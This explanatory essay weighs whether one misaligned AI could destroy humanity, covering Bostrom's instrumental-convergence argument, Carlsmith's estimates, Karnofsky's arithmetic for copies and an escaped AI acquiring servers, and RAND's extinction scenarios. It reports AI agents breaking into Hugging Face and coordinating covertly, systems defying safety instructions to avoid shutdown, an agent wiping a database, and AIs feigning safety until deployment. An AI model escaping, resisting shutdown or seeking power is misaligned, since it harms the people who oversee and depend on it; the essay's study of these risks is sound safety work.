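# Can a single misaligned AI destroy humanity? The arguments, the tabletop exercises and the role of warning shots

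## What exactly is the question?

Whether a single misaligned AI could destroy humanity is a question in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause serious harm and how people could prevent it. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which players take roles and respond to an unfolding scenario, while a facilitator runs it and decides what their actions achieve. In one such crisis exercise in Washington, D.C., according to a participant, players responded to an AI that had turned on its makers by shutting down AI systems across the world. At the end they concluded that they had lost anyway, because a very capable AI was by then hiding on a few computers.

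The players' verdict depends on assumptions about how capable the AI was, how many copies of it there were, and what people had already put under its control. People who ask whether one AI could destroy humanity often have different cases in mind, and the answer may differ between them.

### Training, weights and misalignment

Programmers create a modern AI system by setting up a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and letting computers tune those numbers on data, rather than by writing the system's behaviour line by line. In the first stage, pre-training, the system learns to predict patterns in text, images and code that people have produced. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some of the attempts, and the computers adjust the weights to make similar attempts more likely. The trained model is a file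 of numbers. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run many copies of the model, each called an instance. One model may have millions of instances at once, all with the same weights but with different instructions, tools and records of what they have done so far.

Many of these instances now work as agents. The *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body appointed by the UN General Assembly, defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals using the tools available to it. The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

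An AI system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour conflict with what its developers and users intend. Training can cause this unintentionally because it reinforces whatever scores well, including tricks that earn a high score without doing the task. Researchers call this problem reward hacking. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a thematic brief of September 2026, identifies it as one route to misaligned goals. The panel distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system that lacks knowledge or misreads a request gives wrong answers, and more competence often fixes that. But when a capable system's actions all work together towards a goal that the user does not share, more competence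 makes things worse because the system gets better at reaching that goal.

A rogue AI is a misaligned AI that acts on its own against the wishes of those responsible for it. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to using these terms for the July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They fear that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, and neglect the design of its environment and management's decisions, will make the company's defence for it. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* goes further. It denies that such agents have goals of their own and says they broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly.

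These objections matter when a court or regulator must assign blame, but they are less useful for judging how dangerous such systems are. The definition of a rogue AI doesn't require it to form its own goals, resent its makers or be conscious. An agent that pursues its assigned task by means its makers forbade fits the definition, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

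### One instance, one model or one fleet

"A single AI" may mean one running instance, one model with all its instances, or everything one developer runs, including older and smaller models and the systems that monitor the others.

Suppose a model manages computer systems for a hospital chain, and one instance, after an odd sequence of inputs, starts trying to keep itself running. It has one set of passwords. Its weights are on the developer's servers, and the developer can cut the connection. Other copies of the model are still working as intended, and one of them may well flag the strange logins. To threaten anyone far beyond the hospitals, the instance would first have to obtain the weights file, find hardware to run it on, and stay unnoticed while it expanded.

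Suppose instead that the fault lies in the weights, so that every instance would do the same given the chance. The hospital's administrator, a bank's fraud checker and the program that screens a ministry's network for intruders could then all be the same untrustworthy model. Such an AI starts with access to thousands of organisations and doesn't need to break in. But the developer can withdraw the model everywhere at once and restore its predecessor, provided nobody has copied the weights elsewhere. This remedy fails if all the developer's models share the fault, as they might if the company trained newer models on the output of older ones or let a faulty model write the training code for the rest. People would then have to use another company's AIs or do without AI.

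One instance going rogue is also far more likely than all of them doing so by coincidence. If each of *n* instances goes rogue independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a million instances and a one-in-a-million chance for each, that is about 63 per cent. The chance that they all do is *p*ⁿ, which is effectively zero. Copies that go rogue together therefore need a common cause: a flaw in the shared weights, a signal that all of them recognise, or a way to communicate. A developer that can show a very low rate of misbehaviour has partly addressed the worry that all the copies will go rogue, but not the worry that one will, because the number of instances may grow faster than the rate falls.

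Real cases can lie in between. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* recounts that OpenAI expected its agents in the Hugging Face incident to work independently in separate test environments, but they found a way to communicate and divided the work. According to Social Europe, a minority refused to take part, objecting that the hacking was unethical and outside the scope of their task. OpenAI traces the intrusion primarily to one internal research model, so shared weights seem to make joint action easier without guaranteeing it.

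How much a lone instance could do depends above all on its ability. Many arguments about rogue AI concern a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. These arguments may fail for a system that is merely very good at breaking into computers.

### Without whose help?

The question is also about an AI that acts without help. At a minimum, this means that nobody knowingly assists it. It is less clear whether people it deceives, pays or blackmails count as help. A courier who delivers a parcel for an anonymous customer is not an accomplice, but the plan may fail without him. An argument that lets the AI hire such people can assume a much less capable AI than an argument in which machines must do every physical task.

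"Without help" may also mean that no other AIs take its side. Whether that condition is met depends on whether "a single AI" means one instance or one model. If a rogue instance persuades ten thousand copies of itself to join it, it has had help from other AIs only if each instance counts as a separate AI.

People may also have already handed power to the AI. An AI that runs a data centre, a company's bank accounts or a weapons system before it goes rogue has no need to seize them. *The Loss of Control Playbook: Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, deals with this most carefully. It separates an AI's abilities from its affordances (the resources and opportunities within its reach) and its permissions (what people have authorised it to do with them). It describes a "state of vulnerability" in which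 advanced AI systems have acquired, or could independently acquire, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. Only access that people granted counts as help in the sense at issue here, not access that the AI could gain by its own efforts.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI systems into higher-stakes work with wider permissions. If they are right, a rogue AI that nobody has delegated anything to may be rare in practice. The case is still useful to consider because it isolates how much the AI's own ability adds to the danger.

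### Four outcomes

"Destroy humanity" is also vague. The mildest outcome of a rogue AI is a contained incident, in which the system does some harm but people stop it and repair the damage. Such an incident may serve as a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that shows a danger clearly enough that people could act on it. A worse outcome is a catastrophe with mass deaths, after which the survivors remain in charge and can rebuild. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive, and extinction means that everyone dies.

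Some of these outcomes can happen without the others. Disempowerment could come about with few deaths, and a pandemic could kill hundreds of millions while leaving human institutions in control. Each outcome also needs its own argument. Showing that an AI could start a pandemic does not show that it could kill the last survivors, and an AI that depended on people to run its power stations would have a reason to rule them and keep them alive. Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and, on most readings, permanent disempowerment.

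### Degrees of loss of control

Before a rogue AI could cause any of the graver outcomes, there would have to be a loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Researchers disagree about how bad the situation must be for the term to apply. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four prominent definitions, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They rated each for severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and for persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way), using economic damage as a proxy for both. A loss of *D* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀ *D* / log₁₀ (5.5 × 10¹⁴), so one dollar scores 0 and 550 trillion dollars, their illustrative figure for an existential catastrophe,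 scores 100.

The lowest degree is Deviation, which covers limited harm that people can contain easily and cheaply. Its upper limit is a score of 62, or about $1.4 billion. In a 2011 assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. Their examples include a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. They do not count Deviation as loss of control proper.

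Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind. In one, which Kalra and Boudreaux published in 2025, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and it includes the remaining four scenarios, all of which involve human extinction. The paper's example of a catastrophe that severe is a nuclear winter that causes a prolonged collapse of agriculture.

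The scheme sorts damage well but handles persistence poorly. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for the two scales, so they gave each scenario the same dollar estimate on both. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph has no place for an event that is very hard to stop but has so far cost nothing, such as an AI that sits quietly on a few computers after a worldwide shutdown. They do acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which the moment of loss is hard to identify before the damage appears. They also leave out disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, even though they describe existential catastrophe as the point at which humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense.

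Other definitions don't use a dollar threshold. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The UN panel's September brief, according to the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), considers control lost once people have no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, hold it within limits or shut it down. The Panel's definition doesn't mention consequences, so an AI in hiding is out of control from the day it escapes. Under RAND's definition, whether that AI is out of control depends largely on how one reads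 "potentially".

The Panel's wording can include rather small events. Stix and colleagues point out that a similar definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, read literally, would cover a shopping agent that bought something without asking. The International AI Safety Report avoids this problem by requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise applies the term only when an operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome.

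In 2026, people have used "loss of control" in the wider sense. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and gave the OpenAI agents as his example, the Hindustan Times reports. People regained control in that case. A single rogue AI could cause disempowerment or extinction only if people could not regain control.

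## Why might one rogue AI be enough?

To regain control of a rogue AI, people would have to switch it off, cut its access or defeat it in a contest. The classic argument that they might manage none of these concerns a superintelligence, and it has four premises:

1. The AI's goals conflict with what people want.
2. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown serve almost any goal, so the AI has reason to do both.
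3. The AI can gain resources and abilities faster than people can notice and react.
4. Its lead becomes decisive, so that nobody can stop it any longer.

If all four are true, humanity survives only if its survival happens to suit the AI's goals. On this argument, the AI could destroy people simply because they were in its way, even if it didn't hate them.

### Why an AI would seek power

The usual case for premises 1 and 2 comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is useful for any goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

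Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), points out that the two might still be strongly correlated in practice. The thesis therefore removes the hope that a sufficiently clever AI would have to be kind, but it doesn't show that any real AI will have bad goals.

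In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes several ways an AI might come to threaten humanity. The simplest is that someone who wants mass death builds an AI to cause it, though an AI that carries out its maker's wishes isn't rogue in the sense used here. The other routes don't require anyone to intend harm. An army or a company under pressure from rivals may give an AI more autonomy, and the AI may then adopt a harmful intermediate goal in pursuit of the one it was given. Or an AI may find that it can control its own reward signal, and then treat anyone who could interrupt the reward as an obstacle. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which animals with a wire in the brain pressed a lever for pleasure and neglected to eat.

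Premise 2 rests on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. An agent can't advance its goals once it no longer exists, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own life. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goals, because a later version with different goals would no longer pursue the current ones. More intelligence, better technology and more resources also raise its chances of achieving its goals.

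Even a modest goal may have no natural stopping point. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them, since every check makes success slightly more certain. The argument holds only if the AI maximises its expected success and has no better use for the resources. Bostrom adds that an agent with weak technology may find that expansion takes more resources than it is worth, and that rivals with similar powers complicate the argument in ways he thought nobody fully understood.

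### Why the lead might become decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to prevail over everyone else combined. Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Katja Grace summarises his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of her online reading group on the book. In the historical cases he considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. How much power such a lead gives depends on how fast the technology is improving.

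Suppose two projects follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If ability doubles every *T* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/*T*). With a doubling time of a year, the leader is 19 per cent ahead, which a rival could offset with more staff or computers. With a doubling time of a week, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 8,000.

The reason to expect such speed comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines clever enough to improve their own design would find further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, took up the idea with several colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010). Bengio adds that a machine with human learning ability would have advantages that no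 person has, because it could copy itself onto other computers and the copies could pool what each had learned.

*Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists the abilities Bostrom thought would matter most in an AI: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He counts one of these as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. An AI might not need to reach that level in every area at once, since one that was good enough at AI research could build the other skills itself.

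Premise 4 is also stronger than extinction would require. An AI could destroy both civilisation and itself without ever having a decisive strategic advantage, which it would need only to rule or to outlast its victims.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objects to premises 3 and 4 in a passage he contributed to Grace's summary. He argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate everyone else, and that a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs the difference in size. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. By the same reasoning, a developer spending $100 billion would have to become about 100 times as productive.

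A reader replied that an AI wouldn't have to outproduce the whole economy. It could aim only to surpass the world's main armies, or it could steal what others produce. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that theft benefits only someone who is better at it than everyone else. He thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force. He made an exception for a rapid jump in ability that surprised the world, so the disagreement depends on premise 3.

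Other readers brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred men each. Critics pointed out that many local rebels had joined the Spanish and that European diseases had done much of the damage. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought this made the comparison better. He wrote that an AI would also have help from humans, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. On that reading, the conquests show only that a small force can win by recruiting others.

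The instances of a single AI would also have to act together to gain a decisive advantage. Grace notes that they could collectively be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still lack that advantage, because different companies and governments would be using them for different purposes.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or a single winner. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain by holding power over people. To estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, he assigns a probability to each of six claims, assuming the earlier ones are true.

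| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
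| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For a reader who is sure of the first two steps, the chance of catastrophe is about 10 per cent, the product of the remaining four probabilities. If power-seeking AIs had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, the chance would be 38 per cent on these numbers.

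Carlsmith is least sure about the difficulty of alignment. He writes that an AI could pretend to be safe until someone deploys it, but that this is a fairly specific kind of behaviour and developers will be looking for it. Unless an AI deceives them successfully, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in time. But he also expects less careful developers to deploy doubtful systems anyway, which puts pressure on the rest to follow. He sees a 35 per cent chance that the trillion-dollar failure never happens, partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and people to learn from them.

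He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. A long chain of premises can make an estimate too low, because people hesitate to give any one step a very high probability and because a catastrophe could happen by a route that skips a step. His estimate could also be too high, because most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

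Carlsmith's fifth step concerns power-seeking "in aggregate", so his 5 per cent estimate includes futures in which many systems, made by different companies, each take a share of control. The probability that a single AI takes control without allies must be lower, but he doesn't say by how much.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Even if each could do only what a skilled person working remotely can do, they could win because there would be so many of them.

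Training a modern AI takes far more computation than running one copy of it. A developer who has just finished training a human-level system therefore has enough computing power to run an enormous number of copies, and the number follows from a simple division:

copies = training compute ÷ (compute per copy per second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky takes his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power such an AI would need. He assumes that it arrives around 2036, that training takes 10³⁰ basic calculations, and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

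10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸

That makes about 320 million copies, each working for a year. They would outnumber US military personnel by more than a hundred to one and equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money, which their owner could spend on hardware for more copies. Both inputs are rough, and a tenfold error in either changes the answer tenfold, but even 32 million skilled workers with a common purpose would be a serious opponent.

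One objection is that the developer may have spent its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies of the AI. Karnofsky replies that a developer who could raise the money for a speculative project could surely raise as much again once the project had worked.

The calculation assumes that the AIs have the developer's hardware. Take away the data centres and the result is very different. Suppose that a copy escapes and gets hold of ten servers, each of which can perform 10¹⁶ calculations per second. How many copies can run at once is simply the available speed divided by the speed that one copy needs:

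(10 × 10¹⁶) ÷ 10¹⁴ = 1,000

A thousand tireless experts could do a great deal of harm, but they would only match the workforce of one medium-sized company among many. To match the 320 million, the escaped AI would need about 3.2 million such servers. Starting from ten, it would have to double its hardware a little over 18 times, which would take about a year and a half at one doubling a month. Towards the end it would be acquiring more than a million servers a month, which would be hard to miss.

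Karnofsky thinks a small number of AIs could grow in this way, by making money and finding people, whether complicit or deceived, to rent servers for them. How far an escaped AI could spread before people or other AIs stopped it is a separate question. His main argument, though, is about a whole model or a whole fleet going wrong. These AIs are already running in vast numbers on hardware that people have given them, and they keep it either by hiding what they are doing or by making themselves too dangerous to attack.

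The argument also assumes that the copies cooperate. Karnofsky acknowledges this. He sets aside whether AIs would turn on people and asks only what would happen if they did so together. Evidence from the Hugging Face incident is mixed, because the agents teamed up without being prompted but a minority reportedly refused.

### Would an AI pursue its goals so relentlessly?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace tests every part of the argument, beginning with what it means to have a goal. A utility maximiser always takes the action it expects to produce the most of what it values, so almost any goal gives it a reason to control everything. But a system can steer reliably towards an outcome without searching for every possible way to reach it. Grace imagines an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It makes plans and studies the market but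 never considers manipulating everyone's brains, because it wasn't built for that kind of behaviour.

Grace argues that customers would prefer such systems, because if a maximiser does damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong, it will be a bad product long before it can threaten the world. Bengio also expects strong pressure in the opposite direction, since companies and armies may find that more autonomy makes their systems more effective. Grace concedes that the market will probably favour more goal-directedness than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people, but she sees no reason to expect an extreme degree of it. The objection has less force against Carlsmith's argument, which deliberately avoids models of utility maximisation and requires only that the system make plans and understand the uses of power.

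Grace also doubts that a takeover is worthwhile for most goals. She argues that someone who wants to win a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time accumulating resources to invest in better chess. Taking over the world is also so difficult and takes so many resources that she considers it an absurd first step toward nearly every human goal. Defenders of the argument reply that a takeover would be much easier for a superintelligence. Bostrom expects mature technology to make resources so easy to acquire that getting more would be worthwhile even for marginal uses. Grace accepts that a takeover would be easier for an AI than for her, but asks whether it would be easy enough to become obviously the best move. Nobody has worked that out, and the answer must depend on how powerful the AI already is.

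Short-term goals are only a partial safeguard. An AI with a short task has less to gain from lasting power, but it could still use forbidden means to complete the task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while working on assigned tasks.

Premise 1 is also open to the objection that people's values differ and the world survives this, so an AI whose values are only slightly off may be no worse than a stranger in charge. Grace compares learning values to learning faces. Image generators trained on many photographs almost never leave out the nose, and a system that has learned values from plenty of examples may come similarly close. Bengio answers that power magnifies small errors. For example, society wants companies to provide useful goods but can only instruct them to make a profit within the law, and larger companies are better at finding legal ways to profit without providing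 useful goods. Grace grants one large exception to her argument, which is that a system that only pretended to have learned the right values could have almost any values.

### Does more intelligence mean more power?

Grace thinks humans became powerful by drawing on what other people had discovered, built and organised, so an AI cleverer than people wouldn't necessarily be more powerful than they are. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. So we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

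This is a good objection to a lone AI at or slightly above human level, but copying weakens it. Three hundred million instances that share what they learn are much more like a society than like a genius. Grace herself guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating. They might lack standing, though, because much of a modern person's power comes from the right to own property, sign contracts and hold office, which people can refuse to machines. She thinks a great deal depends on the total amount of AI thinking and on how much of it serves the AI's own ends. If the total is equivalent to slightly more than one von Neumann, it can't take over the world, but if it is equivalent to a million civilisations, it probably can.

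The computer scientist Ernest Davis makes a related point in a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence would compare to us as we compare to mice. Davis asks what would follow if the gap were more like the one between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants are far cleverer than mice but do not rule them. The comparison shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but elephants can't design tools or build on what earlier elephants discovered, and the AIs in question could do both.

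Companies are perhaps a better test, because they pursue goals that differ from the public's and can do far more than any individual. Grace argues that the case for AI catastrophe, if sound, would therefore also prove that corporations will destroy the world. Bengio uses the same comparison as a warning. A company has to act through people, who can refuse, resign or talk to the police. He asks readers to imagine a company that is cleverer than any existing one and doesn't need people to carry out its decisions. So the comparison supports Grace's argument only while AIs depend on human cooperation.

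### Could one agent be best at everything?

Another objection is based on specialisation. To overpower everyone, an AI would have to be close to the best in the world at strategy, persuasion, computer security, engineering and running large organisations at once. No human comes near this. Talented people tend to be good at many things, but the best surgeon is never also the best general and the best salesman, because mastering one field takes time away from the others. If AIs are similar, any generalist will lose to specialised systems in their strongest fields. On this view, an agent's power depends on how its abilities compare with those of the agents around it, so a world in which every AI becomes more capable may be no easier to conquer.

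Others reply that general-purpose models have tended to improve at most tasks together, as OpenAI's language models did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A model can learn both medicine and law, while a person who studies one has less time for the other. Developers will also want their systems to plan, persuade and manage, because businesses pay for those skills. Separate copies of a model could also specialise in different tasks.

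The reply works better against people than against other AIs. One system might well surpass every human at everything and still lose to a collection of specialised systems with more hardware. Grace adds that the right comparison is with people who have the latest AI tools, and who therefore get stronger as AI does. She expects agents to keep their advantage mainly where speed matters, such as in a fast-changing contest, and much less in large projects where a person has time to consult a tool. The objection depends more on whether anyone would have defensive AIs ready, and whether those could be trusted, than on any comparison of abilities.

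### How far can thinking go without experiment?

Premise 3 assumes that a fast mind makes fast progress, which isn't true of every problem. An exact quantum-mechanical description of a moderately large molecule would need more memory than any computer could have, so chemists use approximations and test them in the laboratory. Other problems can't be solved without more information. No one, however clever, could work out from a few seconds of video of a falling apple that all masses attract each other. Grace notes that weather and other chaotic systems also limit prediction, and she expects cheap intelligence to speed up science most where thinking was the bottleneck, which it often isn't in medicine.

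If a plan for world domination needs trial and error, it takes longer, some of the trials fail, and people may notice. Believers in rapid takeover can answer that some experiments are quick. An AI can test a piece of software thousands of times in a day, so hacking and much of AI research offer quick feedback. It might also have ordinary research institutes do its laboratory work without seeing anything unusual in the request, or start from published experimental results.

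Given these replies, premise 3 is most plausible for abilities that an AI can practise entirely on a computer, including improving AI itself. It is least plausible for developing new medicines, machines or weapons, where materials, equipment and living things limit the pace of progress. An AI could therefore become very dangerous to computer networks years before it could do without the people who maintain them.

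## Could an AI kill everyone without human help?

Even an AI that could outwit everyone would need some physical means of killing eight billion people, including those on remote islands and in polar research stations. Public debate tends to skip this problem and go straight to the probability of doom. The estimates in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) range from 99.99 per cent, given by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that all such numbers are gut feelings.

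In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon took a different approach and tried to describe how an AI could kill everyone.

### The search for a scenario

The researchers hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill everyone. They then tried to disprove their hypothesis by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which many people regard as existential dangers. For each, they worked out whether it could kill everyone and what an AI would have to do to make that happen. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and they left aside whether an AI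 would want to kill anyone.

A single convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis of this kind, but three failed scenarios don't prove it, because another might succeed. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario that only might work isn't enough.

Nuclear war was the weakest candidate. The team considered whether a government might give an AI a role in launch decisions, and whether an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data or seize control of poorly guarded systems. But even if an AI fired all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, Vermeer expects that some people would survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

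The researchers could neither establish that pathogens are a likely extinction risk nor rule it out. Vermeer writes that the key limitation is reach, because communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND researchers call this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification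 of our hypothesis". They call it only potential because they could not see what an AI would contribute.

Other RAND researchers disagree about the wider danger. At a panel discussion that The Debrief covered, Nidhi Kalra pointed to humanity's long record of resilience, while Benjamin Boudreaux thought that AI was a threat to humanity's future and that extinction was only one form the threat could take.

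### Counting the survivors

Vermeer illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical disease that kills 99.99 per cent of people. The number of survivors is the population multiplied by the share who live:

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so 800,000 would be far more than enough. Each additional nine in the death rate divides the number of survivors by ten.

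| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion |
|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

Experts and experienced forecasters debated such dangers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. To get below that number, an attacker would have to kill all but one in 1.6 million people. Lethality alone cannot achieve this, because a threat that killed everyone it reached would still leave 80 million survivors if it missed one person in a hundred.

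Survivors matter to the definition because extinction is permanent, while a species reduced to 800,000 may recover. The survivors would still be in a desperate position. If the deaths fell evenly, a city of a million would have a hundred people left. The RAND report acknowledges that such a population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that an attacker might combine several methods, so no single one would have to reach everyone. The arithmetic therefore shows how hard it is to kill everyone at once, but it doesn't show that the survivors would last.

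### What the AI would need

The researchers identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction. Most of them depend on something outside the AI.

| Requirement | Does it depend on people, robots or industry? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No, although a person could supply the objective |
| Control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Industry, and people or robots to do the physical work |
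| The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping and to avoid detection | People |
| The ability to survive and keep operating without human maintainers | Robots and industry |

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had all four, perhaps without meaning to.

Going by the list, the AI would need people at the beginning, if only by tricking them into helping, but would have to manage without them by the end. Only an AI with its own machines could avoid using people from the start.

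### If the AI were already in charge

A month after the study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on such dangers, published a reply objecting that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. Its main objection was that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later. Conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone in the country they want to rule. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI might likewise show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, or manipulate people's beliefs so that few of them tried to resist. Once it had permanent control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any period it chose.

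An AI might not have to aim for human extinction to cause it. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* accepts that an AI might ignore people in remote places because they posed no threat, but predicts that they would die anyway as the AI's industry expanded. An industry that doubles in size every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty. Its waste heat or its demand for land and sunlight could make the Earth uninhabitable long before it ran out of materials. The article adds that people might survive if the AI cared about them even slightly.

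The RAND team's first requirement, a deliberate wish to cause extinction, applies to the three scenarios the team studied but not to an AI that already runs the world's industry. Bostrom's argument from superior capability doesn't require such a wish either, since in it people die because they are in the way.

The Dutch example is less persuasive than it looks. Germany had an army in the country to enforce the surrender, and it lost the Netherlands five years later because other countries kept fighting. An AI would have to make everyone surrender, or ensure that those who held out could never threaten it.

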